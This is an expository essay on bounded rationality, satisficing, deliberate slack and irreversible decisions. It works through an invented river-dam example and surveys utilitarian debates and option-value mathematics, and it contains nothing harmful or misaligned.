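# Limited calculation and deliberate slack as protection against irreversible error

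## What the argument claims and the concepts it uses

Decision theory is the study of how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain. Its standard advice is to work out the value of each option and choose the one with the highest. Utilitarians give the same advice, taking the value of an act to be the total welfare it brings about for everyone. Critics think this advice is dangerous when the calculations may be wrong and the choice can't be undone. They argue that in such cases people do better to calculate less, or to knowingly settle for less than the calculated best.

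In an invented example, a regional authority owns a forested river valley. It can flood the valley behind a large dam, build a small power plant that leaves the forest standing, or do nothing. How much the dam and the plant are worth depends on whether the coming decades are wet or dry. Using thirty years of river records, the authority's engineers estimate a 70 percent chance of wet decades. The plans compare as follows, in millions.

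| Plan | Worth if wet | Worth if dry | Calculated value (70% wet) | Value at the true odds (40% wet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 150 | 10 | 108 | 66 |
| Small plant | 110 | 80 | 101 | 92 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The dam comes out 7 million ahead, so the authority builds it. But the thirty years on record happened to be wet, and the true chance is 40 percent. At those odds the dam is worth 26 million less than the small plant. By the time anyone has enough data to see the mistake, the forest is under water. An authority that had started with the small plant could still have built the dam later.

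### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument for holding back runs like this:

1. Calculations of value contain errors.
2. Picking the option with the highest calculated value favours options whose errors flatter them.
3. Some of the resulting mistakes are irreversible.
4. Limits on search, or deliberate slack, reduce a decision-maker's exposure to those mistakes.
5. The value that the decision-maker gives up this way is smaller than the loss avoided.

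Few people dispute that calculations contain errors. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2022) confirmed by experiment that complexity leads people to misjudge the values of their options. They then examined hundreds of millions of chess moves by highly experienced players. The moves fitted a model in which people stop at a good enough option, and did not fit one in which they maximise. Chess players can see the whole position, so their errors come only from the difficulty of the calculation. The valley authority's error came instead from bad data, since its arithmetic was correct.

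The claim about flattering errors is statistical, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. In the valley, the unrepresentative record inflated the estimate for the small plant by 9 million and that for the dam by 42 million, which is why the dam ranked first.

Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises. Suppose the authority suspects, with probability p, that its record is too wet in just this way. The small plant is then the better choice on average if 26p is greater than 7(1 − p), that is, if p is above 7/33, or about 21 percent. An authority that put p at 30 percent and included it in the calculation would choose the small plant by ordinary maximising, with no special principle of restraint. One that put p at 10 percent would build the dam, and would be right to, given its beliefs. A defender of the argument therefore has to explain why anyone should hold back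 when a calculation that includes their doubts still favours going ahead. One possible answer is that people often cannot put a number on their doubt. Another is that the number they choose is too low, for the same reasons that they made the original error.

### Expected utility and strict optimisation

The expected utility of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has a small example, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If value is simply money, the gamble is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. Raise the chance of losing to two thirds and it is worth 0. For a gamble P with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general formula is

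V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u(x) is the value of outcome x to the person choosing.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the rule its modern defence in 1944. They proved that a person whose preferences meet three conditions ranks gambles exactly as the formula does. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. No outcome may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else at any probability, however small. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which of them the person prefers. These conditions concern consistency, and the theorem takes the person's probabilities as given, so the valley authority can meet all three and still flood its forest.

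Strict optimisation means choosing the option with the highest calculated expected value, without allowing for faults in the calculation. An authority that factors in a 30 percent chance that its own records are wrong still maximises expected utility, but it is no longer optimising strictly. Some objections to maximising apply only to the strict version.

### Satisficing

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed a less demanding account of rational choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He pointed out that the usual theory required people to attach a definite value to every outcome and left no room for "unanticipated consequences". He saw no evidence that anyone could assign such values in a choice of any complexity. In his simpler account, people rate outcomes only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Someone selling a house, for example, might regard $15,000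 as satisfactory. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller takes the first that is at least that amount. Psychologists call such a threshold an aspiration level.

Satisficing means accepting an option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one. Simon gave the procedure this name only in 1956. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reduce his basic model to three steps: set an aspiration level, search until an option meets it, and adjust the level if none does within a fixed period.

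How much protection this gives depends on what the decision-maker compares with the standard. In one of Simon's versions, the chooser decides which outcomes would be satisfactory, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory. Suppose the valley authority sets its standard at 60 million. The dam fails because dry decades would leave it worth 10. The small plant passes because its possible outcomes are 110 and 80. The authority never uses the figure of 70 percent, so the error in that figure does no harm. With a standard of 100, no plan passes, and Simon's chooser lowers the standard or looks for further options. If the authority lowers it gradually, the small plant qualifies at 80, before the dam does at 10. Lowering the standard this way selects the option with the best worst case, a rule that Simon listed separately as max-min.

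If the authority instead compares each plan's overall calculated value with a standard of 100, both the dam, at 108, and the small plant, at 101, pass. The authority then accepts whichever plan the engineers happen to present first. The protection in this example therefore came from the worst-case test, not from stopping at a plan that was good enough.

Simon's reason for satisficing also differed from the one at issue here, because it concerned the effort of calculating. In 1957 he wrote of people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". He estimated that sixteen moves of middle-game chess allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and that a player who looks only for a clearly good line could manage by examining fewer than 100. The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar point about someone who bets on a remote digit of π: working out the digit is wasteful if the computing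 costs more than the prize. Computer scientists have since developed the idea as bounded optimality, which Edge describes as optimising the algorithm that makes the choice rather than the action. Faster computers weaken all of these reasons, but they don't help when the problem is missing data, as with a river record that is too short.

Simon did describe something closer to protection in a footnote. He gave students and friends a problem in which one option would lead to either a very large profit or ruin, with odds that nobody could compute. They disliked this gamble and tried to invent options that depended less on the uncertain event. He called this "crude empiricism", and it is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people try to avoid such gambles even when they aren't following a theory.

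Satisficing and maximising can also coincide. In an appendix, Simon worked out the house seller's best acceptance price for each day. It equals the expected sale price if the seller refuses today's offers and sets the best prices from then on. So the ideal maximiser uses a threshold too, though the seller needs almost complete information about future offers to compute it. Artinger and colleagues found that in later research on search, too, the best strategy is often to stop at the first option above some level. Overall, they conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising when people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and can do better when people cannot even list the outcomes. They judge performance by such things as profit or accurate prediction, and a rule can score well on those for years without being tested against an irreversible loss.

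### Slack

Slack is the value, capacity or resources that a decision-maker knowingly leaves unused. An authority that sees both figures and builds the small plant leaves 7 million of calculated value unused. A house seller who accepts $16,000 without knowing that a $25,000 offer would have come the next day has satisficed but has not kept slack, because slack requires some idea of what one is giving up.

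Firms can hold slack as inventory. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon described a company with fluctuating orders that holds a buffer inventory, at a cost, to keep production and employment steady. He and three colleagues treated balancing the costs as an optimisation problem, so in this case a maximiser chooses the slack. Simon also reported some agreement among economists that formal methods for deciding when and how much to reorder had significantly cut the average inventories of American firms. Better calculation therefore removed slack, but we can't tell from the averages whether that slack was waste or protection.

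### Irreversible error

An irreversible error is a mistaken choice that removes options one would have taken with later knowledge. A permanent choice is not always an error, since a permanent dam is a mistake if the river later dries up but not if it keeps flowing.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that the word "irreversible" can become empty. Time runs one way, so in a trivial sense every loss is irreversible. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those working hours are gone. If a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody gets that oil when they otherwise would have. The oil example is awkward for advocates of restraint because restraint also causes losses that nobody can recover. Waiting is not always cautious, either. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so a state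 that puts off cutting emissions until the evidence is complete may already have made an irreversible choice.

Sunstein distinguished two common meanings of irreversibility. The first is lost flexibility. It can be worth giving something up to keep a choice open while information is still arriving, and economists measure this benefit as quasi-option value. The second is the loss of something different in kind from money, such as a species, though he did not claim that such things are infinitely valuable. The definition of irreversible error given above follows the first meaning. The second is a problem for the fifth premise, which needs a common scale to compare what the decision-maker gives up with what it avoids.

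The meaning of "irreversible" also varies between fields, and Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. For decisions, it is most useful to treat irreversibility as a matter of degree. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, placed choices on a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. A choice's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and how well something else could substitute for what was lost. Once people agree on what counts as a substitute, they can measure how irreversible a choice is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time.

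How reversible a decision is depends largely on what people agree to count as a substitute for what was lost. Someone who values the valley for its electricity can replace a failed dam with another power station in a few years, at a known price. Someone who values the old forest has to count removing the dam and then a century or more of growth, and may not accept the new forest as the same thing. The two could agree on every physical fact and still put the dam at different points on the scale of reversibility.

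### Three kinds of restraint

"Calculating less" can mean searching fewer options or evaluating each option less precisely. Declining an option known to be the best may not reduce calculation. Writers often conflate these approaches, which fail in different ways.

Simon's model allows for a search limited to a "considered" subset of everything a person could do. Comparing fewer options leaves fewer chances that one of them owes its high score to a lucky error, but the safe option may be among those left out. An authority that examined only dams of various heights, for example, would never have found the small plant.

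Evaluating each option less precisely can either prevent irreversible errors or cause them. Simon's own framework explains why, because it represents what a person knows about an action as the set of outcomes that might follow from it. A vague evaluation can leave this set too large. The authority keeps the dry decades in the set without knowing how likely they are, so the dam fails the worst-case test. A simplified evaluation can also leave the set too small. If the engineers replace the wet and dry futures with a single average flow, the outcome worth 10 million drops out of the set, and the dam can pass any reasonable test.

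To make the inventory problem computable, Simon and his colleagues assumed that costs follow a quadratic formula. Under that assumption, the decision rule uses the expected level of sales but ignores the spread around it. Two firms with the same costs, stocks and sales forecast would make the same production decision, even if one had steady customers and the other might lose half its orders overnight. The rule is optimal in the simplified world, but Simon claimed only that it was satisfactory, at best, in the real one. He thought people could satisfice either by finding the optimum for a simplified world or by finding a good enough answer for a more realistic one, and that neither method was better in general. When an error would be irreversible, the choice depends on whether the simplification leaves out the possible disaster.

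Declining the best option is slack proper, and it is the only one of the three for which the decision-maker can see in advance how much value is given up. That figure comes from the same calculation that the decision-maker distrusts, so the 7 million in the valley is only an estimate. Slack protects against an error only if the chosen option is less affected by that error or can still be changed later. Suppose a slightly lower dam had a calculated value of 106 million. An authority that chose it would give up 2 million and gain almost no protection, because the dam would drown nearly as much forest and the choice would still rely on the same river record.

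### What different kinds of evidence can show

A philosophical argument can show whether someone who wants the best outcome may consistently accept less, but it cannot show how large or how common the errors are. A proof can establish exactly how much restraint gains and loses under stated assumptions, but not whether any real decision meets them. Artinger and colleagues make this point about the axioms of rational choice, which apply when people can list every outcome. For cases where people cannot, they recommend comparing how well strategies perform on data that was not used to develop them. Controlled tests of this sort can isolate the effect of searching less or keeping more in reserve, but the experimenter can recover from the losses in them, so applying the results to permanent losses is an inference. Field records involve real stakes, but people who keep slack differ from those who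 do not in many other ways, and the same record often fits several decision rules. Simon illustrated this last problem with the demand curve. The economist Gary Becker showed that many rules, some of them irrational, lead people to buy less when prices rise, a pattern that economists had taken as support for maximising.

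## Philosophical arguments over whether a utilitarian should maximise

Utilitarians want the act that produces the most welfare, but many deny that people should always calculate to find it. For the same reasons, they can accept slack while still aiming to do the most good. Others go further and argue that morality doesn't require people to do the most good.

### The standard and the method

In 1971 the philosopher Eugene Bales distinguished a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Critics of utilitarianism had confused the two when they complained that nobody has time to trace all the consequences of an act before performing it. Bales answered that this complaint applies to a decision procedure, not to the criterion. An act can have the best consequences even if nobody has worked them out, just as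 the shortest road to a town is the shortest whether or not a driver has measured it.

By the utilitarian criterion, the valley authority from the earlier example acts rightly if it picks the plan that does the most good. (Some utilitarians count the actual results, others the results one could expect on the evidence.) The criterion does not require the authority to believe its engineers' forecast or to build whichever plan ranks highest in it. If authorities that decide this way repeatedly flood valleys and later regret it, a utilitarian has reason to want them to decide differently.

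Peter Railton applied the distinction to character in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). Consequentialism is the family of views, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their results. Railton imagined a man, Juan, who lives apart from his wife, Linda, and makes an extra trip to see her when she is depressed. The fare would have done more good if he had given it to charity. A consequentialist can still want Juan to be the kind of husband who makes the trip, because people with such attachments may do more good over a lifetime than people who weigh up every fare. Railton accepted the odd consequence that the trip could be wrong even though it came from the character Juan ought to have.

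### Rules for people who make mistakes

Richard Hare built a theory of moral thinking on a similar division in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined two extremes. The archangel knows everything relevant, reasons instantly and has no bias in his own favour, so he can work out the best act afresh each time. At the other extreme is a person who can't reason this way at all and needs firm rules, such as keeping promises and not lying. Real people fall between the two. Hare thought they should live mostly by rules, at what he called the intuitive level, and reason like the archangel, at the critical level, when they have time to choose their rules or when two rules conflict.

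Hare's reasons for relying on rules included lack of time, lack of information and people's tendency to deceive themselves. More data and faster computers would help with the first two but would do little about self-deception, since a person who wants to break a promise can usually find some calculation in favour of breaking it.

A rule that requires slack can pass Hare's test. Suppose a national ministry oversees 100 valleys with the same figures as the earlier example. The dam is worth 7 million more than the small plant where the river record is sound, but 26 million less where the record is misleadingly wet. The ministry is considering a rule that every authority must build the small plant first, even if the dam comes out slightly ahead.

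| Misleading records, out of 100 | Loss avoided by the rule (millions) | Value given up (millions) | Net effect (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 × 26 = 780 | 70 × 7 = 490 | +290 |
| 10 | 10 × 26 = 260 | 90 × 7 = 630 | −370 |

A utilitarian ministry would adopt the rule in the first case and reject it in the second. To know which case it is in, the ministry needs a record of how often such forecasts have failed, which a single authority planning a single dam is unlikely to have.

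The usual objection to following rules is that someone who knows that breaking a rule would do more good has no reason to keep it. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called keeping it "rule worship" in the 1950s. An authority with a sound river record does give up 7 million by following the rule and gets nothing in return. But an authority with a misleading record is just as convinced that its record is sound. If authorities may break the rule whenever their own calculation favours the dam, all 100 will break it, and the ministry's rule will have no effect. A sensible exception would require evidence that does not depend on the suspect record, such as tree rings that show the region's rainfall over several centuries.

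### Accepting less when more is available

In all of this, the utilitarian accepts less in one case only in order to get more overall. In 1984 Michael Slote proposed a more radical view, satisficing consequentialism, on which an act is right if its consequences are good enough, even when the agent could have done better. Part of its appeal is that maximising is so demanding. Slater points out in *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* that maximising makes it wrong to go to the cinema or buy a spare pair of shoes whenever the time or money could do more good elsewhere.

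*Satisficing and Substantive Values* (Hurka, 2014) distinguishes two standards for "good enough". Absolute-level satisficing accepts any outcome above a fixed threshold, while comparative satisficing accepts any outcome reasonably close to the best the agent could achieve. The small plant and the dam both pass a comparative standard of 90 percent of the best calculated value, just as they both passed a fixed standard of 100 million. Satisficing consequentialism permits the authority to build either one and gives it no reason to choose the small plant.

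Slote's example has a further problem as a defence of slack. He imagined a woman who lists her home at a price she considers satisfactory, although she could get more with no added delay or uncertainty. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, suspects that her choice sounds reasonable only because readers find the case hard to imagine, since a higher price usually means a slower or less certain sale. Without that trade-off, the seller is turning down free money. If she has no use for it, she could give it to charity. If she thinks the buyer would use it better, she is not giving up any value overall, so the case no longer shows anyone choosing less than the best.

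The valley authority gives up 7 million because its forecast may be wrong. Slote stipulated that nothing could go wrong with the higher price, so his seller gains no protection by accepting less. Someone could therefore reject his view of the seller completely and still think the authority should build the small plant.

### Bradley's objection and the replies to it

Ben Bradley argued in 2006 that every version of satisficing consequentialism he could formulate lets people go out of their way to prevent good. Suppose a clinic will vaccinate 1,000 children if nobody interferes, and the theory counts 900 as good enough. An official cancels 100 of the appointments for no reason. The result still meets the standard, so the theory permits what the official did.

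Tim Mulgan had earlier constructed a more violent case, which Slater retells. A trolley carrying ten people is heading for a cliff. A bystander can stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a man named Bob so that his body falls in the way. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, so it does about 90 percent as much good as using the sandbag. A theory that sets its standard at 90 percent therefore permits the murder. Raising the standard to 99 percent would rule it out, but the theory would then be almost as demanding as maximising. Maximisers face murder cases too, such as a surgeon who kills one patient to save five with the organs. Slater notes that they can at least reply that the killing has the best consequences. Satisficers have to defend a killing even though, by their own reckoning, a better option was available.

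One line of reply allows people to do less than the best only when doing the best would require a sacrifice from them. John Turri's answer to Mulgan, *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, took this approach. On this view, the official may not cancel appointments, since leaving them alone requires no sacrifice. Turri admitted that he had supplied only a necessary condition for an outcome to be good enough. Bradley examined a version built on self-sacrifice. Slater reports that this version avoids the objection that it permits pointless harm, but agrees with Bradley in rejecting it because it permits selfish acts that seem plainly wrong.

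Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, offers a more developed reply, which measures the burden on people by mental effort instead of by what they give up. He compares two people who could save many lives by giving away the same share of their savings. One has never considered anything like it and would have to set up the donation. The other set up the transfer while sleepwalking, grew used to the idea in a dream, and now only has to leave it alone. Chappell thinks a duty to give would be much more demanding for the first person. In his view, morality can require only a limited amount of effort. People must do as much good as they can within that limit, and if they choose to go beyond it, they must do as much good as that greater effort allows.

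The last clause deals with a case that Slater takes from the philosopher Joe Horton. Two children are about to die in a collapsing building, and a passer-by can save one or both, but either rescue will crush the passer-by's arms. The passer-by may be free to walk away. But if they accept the injury, it would be wrong to save only one child, since saving both would injure them no further. Chappell's view also implies that the official at the clinic acted wrongly, because the official could have done better with no effort.

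Slater then returns to the murder case, making the murder slightly easier than pushing the sandbag. In the example, morality requires no effort, and an agent can do nothing, spend five units of effort to produce 10 units of happiness, or spend slightly more than five to produce 10,000. Each option does the most good possible for its level of effort, so a view with Chappell's structure permits all three. If the second option is shooting Bob and the third is pushing the sandbag, the view therefore permits shooting Bob. Chappell does say that the ceiling should rise when a little more effort would do a huge amount of good. Slater considers two amendments to effort-based views and concludes that they either still permit terrible acts or become too demanding again.

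The most recent proposal, Weber's *When Enough Is Not Enough* (2025), drops both kinds of threshold and instead requires a sufficiently high ratio of good done to burden borne. This ratio takes into account the huge benefit that the sandbag brings for a little extra effort, but someone still has to set the cut-off.

All these replies excuse people from doing the most good because it would be too hard on them. Building the small plant is no easier on the valley authority's officials than building the dam, and takes no more willpower. Chappell's theory would require them to pick whichever plan does more good, but it gives no guidance on how far to trust the engineers. So even a completely successful answer to Bradley would not help resolve the question of irreversible error. Bradley's objection doesn't weaken the case for slack either, since an authority that gives up 7 million to avoid a possible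 loss of 26 million has a reason for doing so.

### When the goal itself may be wrong

A decision-maker can be mistaken about what is worth pursuing, as well as about facts, as the valley authority was about the river. Holden Karnofsky raised this worry about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and act on the best ways of helping others. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, describes this as trying to maximise the return on moral effort, and thinks that reasonable people can share the goal while disagreeing about the details. Karnofsky was a prominent insider who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and was helping to run Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker.

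In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky published *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. He argued that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is sure of having picked the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximise "the good", which they cannot reliably define or measure and about which they disagree among themselves. He thought the movement had mostly avoided disaster so far because its members were moderate and had mixed values like everyone else. He also thought the ideas themselves gave people too little guidance on how to avoid the pitfalls.

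Two months later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's best-known donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Karnofsky wrote afterwards that he was more concerned about the dangers of maximisation, and that he would make the passage on avoiding its pitfalls much less reassuring. He wanted the movement to do more to identify people likely to do harm. He also hoped to see a detailed intellectual case against what he called "hard-core utilitarianism", and thought a good case could be made for pluralism and moderation.

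He also admitted that before the collapse he had been growing less cautious, partly because people associated with FTX seemed to be doing so well by trusting themselves and moving fast. A run of good results like theirs can make rare disasters seem less likely than they are. He now wanted to give more weight to vague misgivings before acting, though he called this a fairly moderate change and still favoured moving faster than he had about five years earlier.

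The collapse of FTX shows that someone close to a movement devoted to doing the most good could do enormous harm, but it can't show that the aim of maximising caused that harm. It is one case, and it involved fraud, which almost any utilitarian would condemn as disastrous in its effects. People who have never heard of utilitarianism also commit fraud.

Karnofsky's argument for moderation must also account for the differences between charities. If some achieve far more than others, a donor who stops at a good one may forgo most of the good the money could have done. Suppose the best charity saves ten lives for the price at which a respectable one saves two. If a donor settles for the respectable one, eight more people die, and those deaths are also irreversible.

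A more direct reply from defenders of maximising is that someone who takes seriously the chance of being wrong about morality will include that chance in the calculation, and so will already be cautious. Suppose the valley authority is 80 percent sure that only human welfare counts, in which case the dam is 7 million better than the small plant. It gives 20 percent to the view that the forest matters in its own right, in which case the dam is 50 million worse. The expected advantage of the dam is then 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 50 = −4.4 million, so the authority builds the plant. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. It treats doubt about morality just as expected utility treats doubt about the weather, provided one can put the two moral views on a common scale.

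The same method can also lead to incautious choices. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that it inherits a problem called fanaticism, in which tiny probabilities of enormous stakes determine the decision. Suppose the authority gives one chance in 10,000 to a strange doctrine on which taming a river is worth a trillion. That adds 100 million to the dam's expected value, which outweighs every ordinary consideration. Baker examines possible repairs, including limits on how much value a theory can assign. Without some repair, whether the method favours restraint depends on which extreme doctrines the authority takes seriously.

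In *When We Don't Know What We Owe*, Stein (2024) takes a middle position. Stein thinks that uncertainty is an acute and underdeveloped problem for effective altruism. Better use of tools from rational choice theory could save parts of the theory, but some widely accepted parts may be beyond saving.

Karnofsky and the defenders of maximising may disagree less than they seem to. The defenders describe how a maximiser would act after weighing every doubt properly, while Karnofsky describes what happens when actual people, with limited self-knowledge, adopt the idea of maximising. Both could be right, in which case a utilitarian would have reason to keep maximising as the criterion of right action but discourage people from using it to make everyday decisions.

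### Deciding how much to decide

Choosing a procedure is itself a decision, and Thorstad sets out two puzzles this raises about people with limited time and ability. He calls one the regress problem. Suppose someone has to decide how much to save for retirement this year. They could pick an amount, or they could first choose a way of deciding, such as consulting a table or building a detailed forecast. They could also consider how best to make that choice, and then how to choose a method for doing so. Each step seems to improve on the last for the same reason, so it is hard to see why anyone should stop. The mental effort also grows quickly, while the benefit of each further step soon shrinks.

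The other puzzle is that sensible methods sometimes lead to choices that look irrational. Thorstad imagines someone booking a hotel for a conference. She decides to take the first room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers breakfast. She passes over an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely adequate one near the top of her price range. Her method was reasonable because it saved time and usually works. Yet she had more reason to take the other room, and if someone pointed this out she would probably change her mind. The economist Frank Knight had accepted this paradox in 1921, writing that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth.

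Herbert Simon's solution was to call behaviour procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. The hotel booking is then rational because the method that produced it was rational. Thorstad objects that this hides real mistakes. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people answer that the ball costs ten cents, when the correct answer is five. Thorstad cites evidence that they have some sense that they may be wrong. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible person lets some errors through. If people were reasonable in not checking, Simon's view requires us to call the answer of ten cents rational as well.

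Slote's approach would make the hotel booking rational because the room was good enough. Thorstad thinks this also excuses too much. He describes a mother who is so occupied with food, work and her children's schooling that she borrows more than she can repay, and her family loses its home. Her attention went where it was most needed, but her family can still blame her for the loan. Satisficing does not stop the regress either, because someone has to choose the standard, the order of the search and the rule for lowering the standard, and each choice can prompt further deliberation.

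Thorstad's own solution, level separation, is to judge each level by itself. An act is rational if no other available act has higher expected utility. A way of deliberating is rational if no other way of deliberating has higher expected utility, taking into account the time and effort it takes. A rational way of deliberating can therefore lead to an irrational act, as it did when the hotel guest booked. This is not a contradiction, because the two judgements concern different things. Thorstad keeps the maximising standard at every level, but he wants philosophers to give at least as much attention to how people decide as to what they do.

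The regress becomes less of a problem in the same way. People face several decision problems at once, and each has its own best answer. At some level the best answer is not to deliberate, since twelfth-order deliberation, for example, would take too much effort and be too unreliable to be worth starting. A rational stopping point therefore normally exists, but this argument doesn't help anyone find it, and stopping too soon can do great harm when a decision is irreversible.

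Level separation implies that a good policy of deliberately limiting calculation does not make every choice that follows it a good one. Suppose the ministry adopts its rule because 30 records in 100 mislead, and one authority has centuries of tree-ring evidence that its own valley really is wet. By Thorstad's standard, the ministry was right to adopt the rule, and the authority still acts irrationally if it follows the rule and builds the small plant. Advocates of restraint may not like this conclusion, but it gives the authority a reason to apply for an exception. The authority would have no such reason if it thought that following a good rule put its choice beyond criticism.

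In the ordinary valleys, the best act is also the one that the best rule requires. Thorstad judges acts by what the agent could expect at the time, and an authority that knows 30 records in 100 are misleading can apply that figure to its own case. A 30 percent chance of a misleading record is enough to make the small plant the better choice. The rule adds nothing for an authority that can apply the figure honestly, but it helps when authorities don't know the figure or when each is sure that its own record is sound.

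Thorstad lists three reasons for using simple methods: they save effort, some full calculations are impossible for us, and in some settings simple rules give better answers than complicated ones. Only the last gives someone with unlimited time and computing power a reason to calculate less, and experiments are needed to tell whether it holds in a given setting.

### Which versions conflict with utilitarianism

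A utilitarian can sort these arguments by supposing that the calculation contains no errors. The valley authority would then have no reason to build the small plant, and Hare's rule-followers could reason like archangels, so their restraint is a way of carrying out utilitarianism. So is restraint based on the value of waiting for information. Level separation also leaves the maximising standard intact. These arguments all reject strict optimisation, which a utilitarian never had to accept.

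Slote's seller would turn down the money even if she had a perfect calculation, so his view conflicts with utilitarianism. Chappell's view conflicts with it less, because he accepts maximising as an account of what people have most reason to do and uses his effort ceiling to settle what is permissible, in the sense connected with blame.

Whether a utilitarian can accept Karnofsky's argument depends on why people should be moderate. If the reason is that they might have misidentified the good, a utilitarian can agree. If the reason is that welfare is only one of several things that matter in themselves, the argument conflicts with the utilitarian account of value. Someone could accept that several things matter in themselves and still maximise, as long as they counted all of them.

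Utilitarians can accept the compatible versions only as far as the facts support them. If only 10 records in 100 are misleading, a ministry that imposes its rule gives up a net 370 million, so the rule is wrong by the ministry's own utilitarian standard.

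## Mathematical results on irreversible choices and repeated gambles

A maximiser can have good reason to hold back even when all its probabilities are correct. If a choice is permanent and useful information is on its way, waiting has value. In a series of bets, a person who keeps some money back can go on betting after a loss. In both settings, one can calculate how much restraint maximising requires, and in some cases it requires none.

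### Waiting for information

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out when it is better to delay a permanent decision. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) presents the model in Michael Hanemann's notation. A planner can develop a tract of wild land now, later or never, but cannot undo the development.

Let d₁ be 1 if the planner develops now and 0 if not. B₁(d₁) is the benefit in the first period, which the planner knows. B₂(d, θ) is the benefit in the second period, where d is 1 if the land is developed by then and θ stands for something still unknown, such as whether a plant on the land has medical uses. E means the average over the possible values of θ. If the planner will learn nothing more, waiting is worth

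V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Here the planner averages the later benefits of each option and picks the option with the higher average. If the planner will learn θ before the second period, waiting is worth

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

Now the planner picks the better option for each value of θ, and the averaging comes afterwards. This can't do worse than choosing one option for all values of θ, so V̂(0) is at least V*(0). Developing now is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] with or without learning, because it leaves nothing to decide in the second period. The prospect of learning can therefore raise the value of waiting, but not the value of developing now. Quasi-option value is the difference V̂(0) − V*(0).

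Suppose that developing a piece of land gains 10 million in the first period and, with equal probability, either gains another 30 million or loses 40 million in the second. Undeveloped land yields nothing, and the planner will know which outcome to expect before the second period.

| Choice | Total if the news is good (millions) | Total if the news is bad (millions) | Average (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
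| Develop now | 40 | −30 | 5 |
| Wait, ignoring the news | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then develop only on good news | 30 | 0 | 15 |

A planner who ignores learning values developing at 5 million and waiting at 0, and so develops, while one who allows for learning values waiting at 15 million and so waits. The quasi-option value is the difference between the two values of waiting, 15 − 0 = 15 million. Waiting costs the 10 million that the land would have earned in the first period if the news is good, but saves 30 million if the news is bad. Developing at once would be the better choice only if the immediate gain were more than 20 million, rather than the 10 million assumed here.

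The decision also depends on the chance of good news and the reliability of that news. With these payoffs, a planner who ignores learning develops whenever the chance of good news is above 43 percent, while one who allows for learning develops only when it is above 75 percent. If a survey gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, waiting is worth 8 million and is still better than developing now. If the survey is right only 70 percent of the time, waiting is worth 4.5 million and the planner should develop now.

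Economists measure quasi-option value in different ways. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, subtracts the better of the two immediate commitments from the value of waiting, which gives 15 − 5 = 10 million in this example. Fisher and Hanemann call that amount the value of information in the whole decision and show that it can't exceed their own measure. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, claimed that the original measure equals the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had defined for business investment. But their definition also gives 10 here, not 15. Fisher's proof cancels terms, which is valid only if waiting is the better choice with or without learning. All the definitions lead to the same decision if the planner uses each one in the comparison it was designed for.

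Fisher and Hanemann applied the model to a wild perennial relative of maize from a remote part of Jalisco, Mexico, which plant breeders hoped to cross with ordinary maize. They assumed a 25 percent chance that preserving its habitat would ever pay and a 90 percent chance that developing the land would. The expected future benefit was $3.111 billion from development and only $0.763 billion from preservation. But the quasi-option value was $0.328 billion, so development was justified only if its first-period benefit exceeded that of preservation by at least that much. They described the example as partly hypothetical, and the figures for development were assumptions. Estimates from real decisions are scarce. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such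 as how much the forest was worth to the rest of the world.

In all these cases the planner maximises expected value. The OECD chapter points out that someone who already plans each step in the light of what they will learn does not need to calculate quasi-option value separately. The valley authority's original table left learning out. If the authority could build the small plant, find out whether the coming decades would be wet, and then switch to the dam at no cost, starting small would be worth 0.7 × 150 + 0.3 × 80 = 129 million, against 108 million for the dam. Even if delay and rebuilding cost 20 million, the small plant would still be the right choice. This holds even if the authority fully trusts its 70 percent figure.

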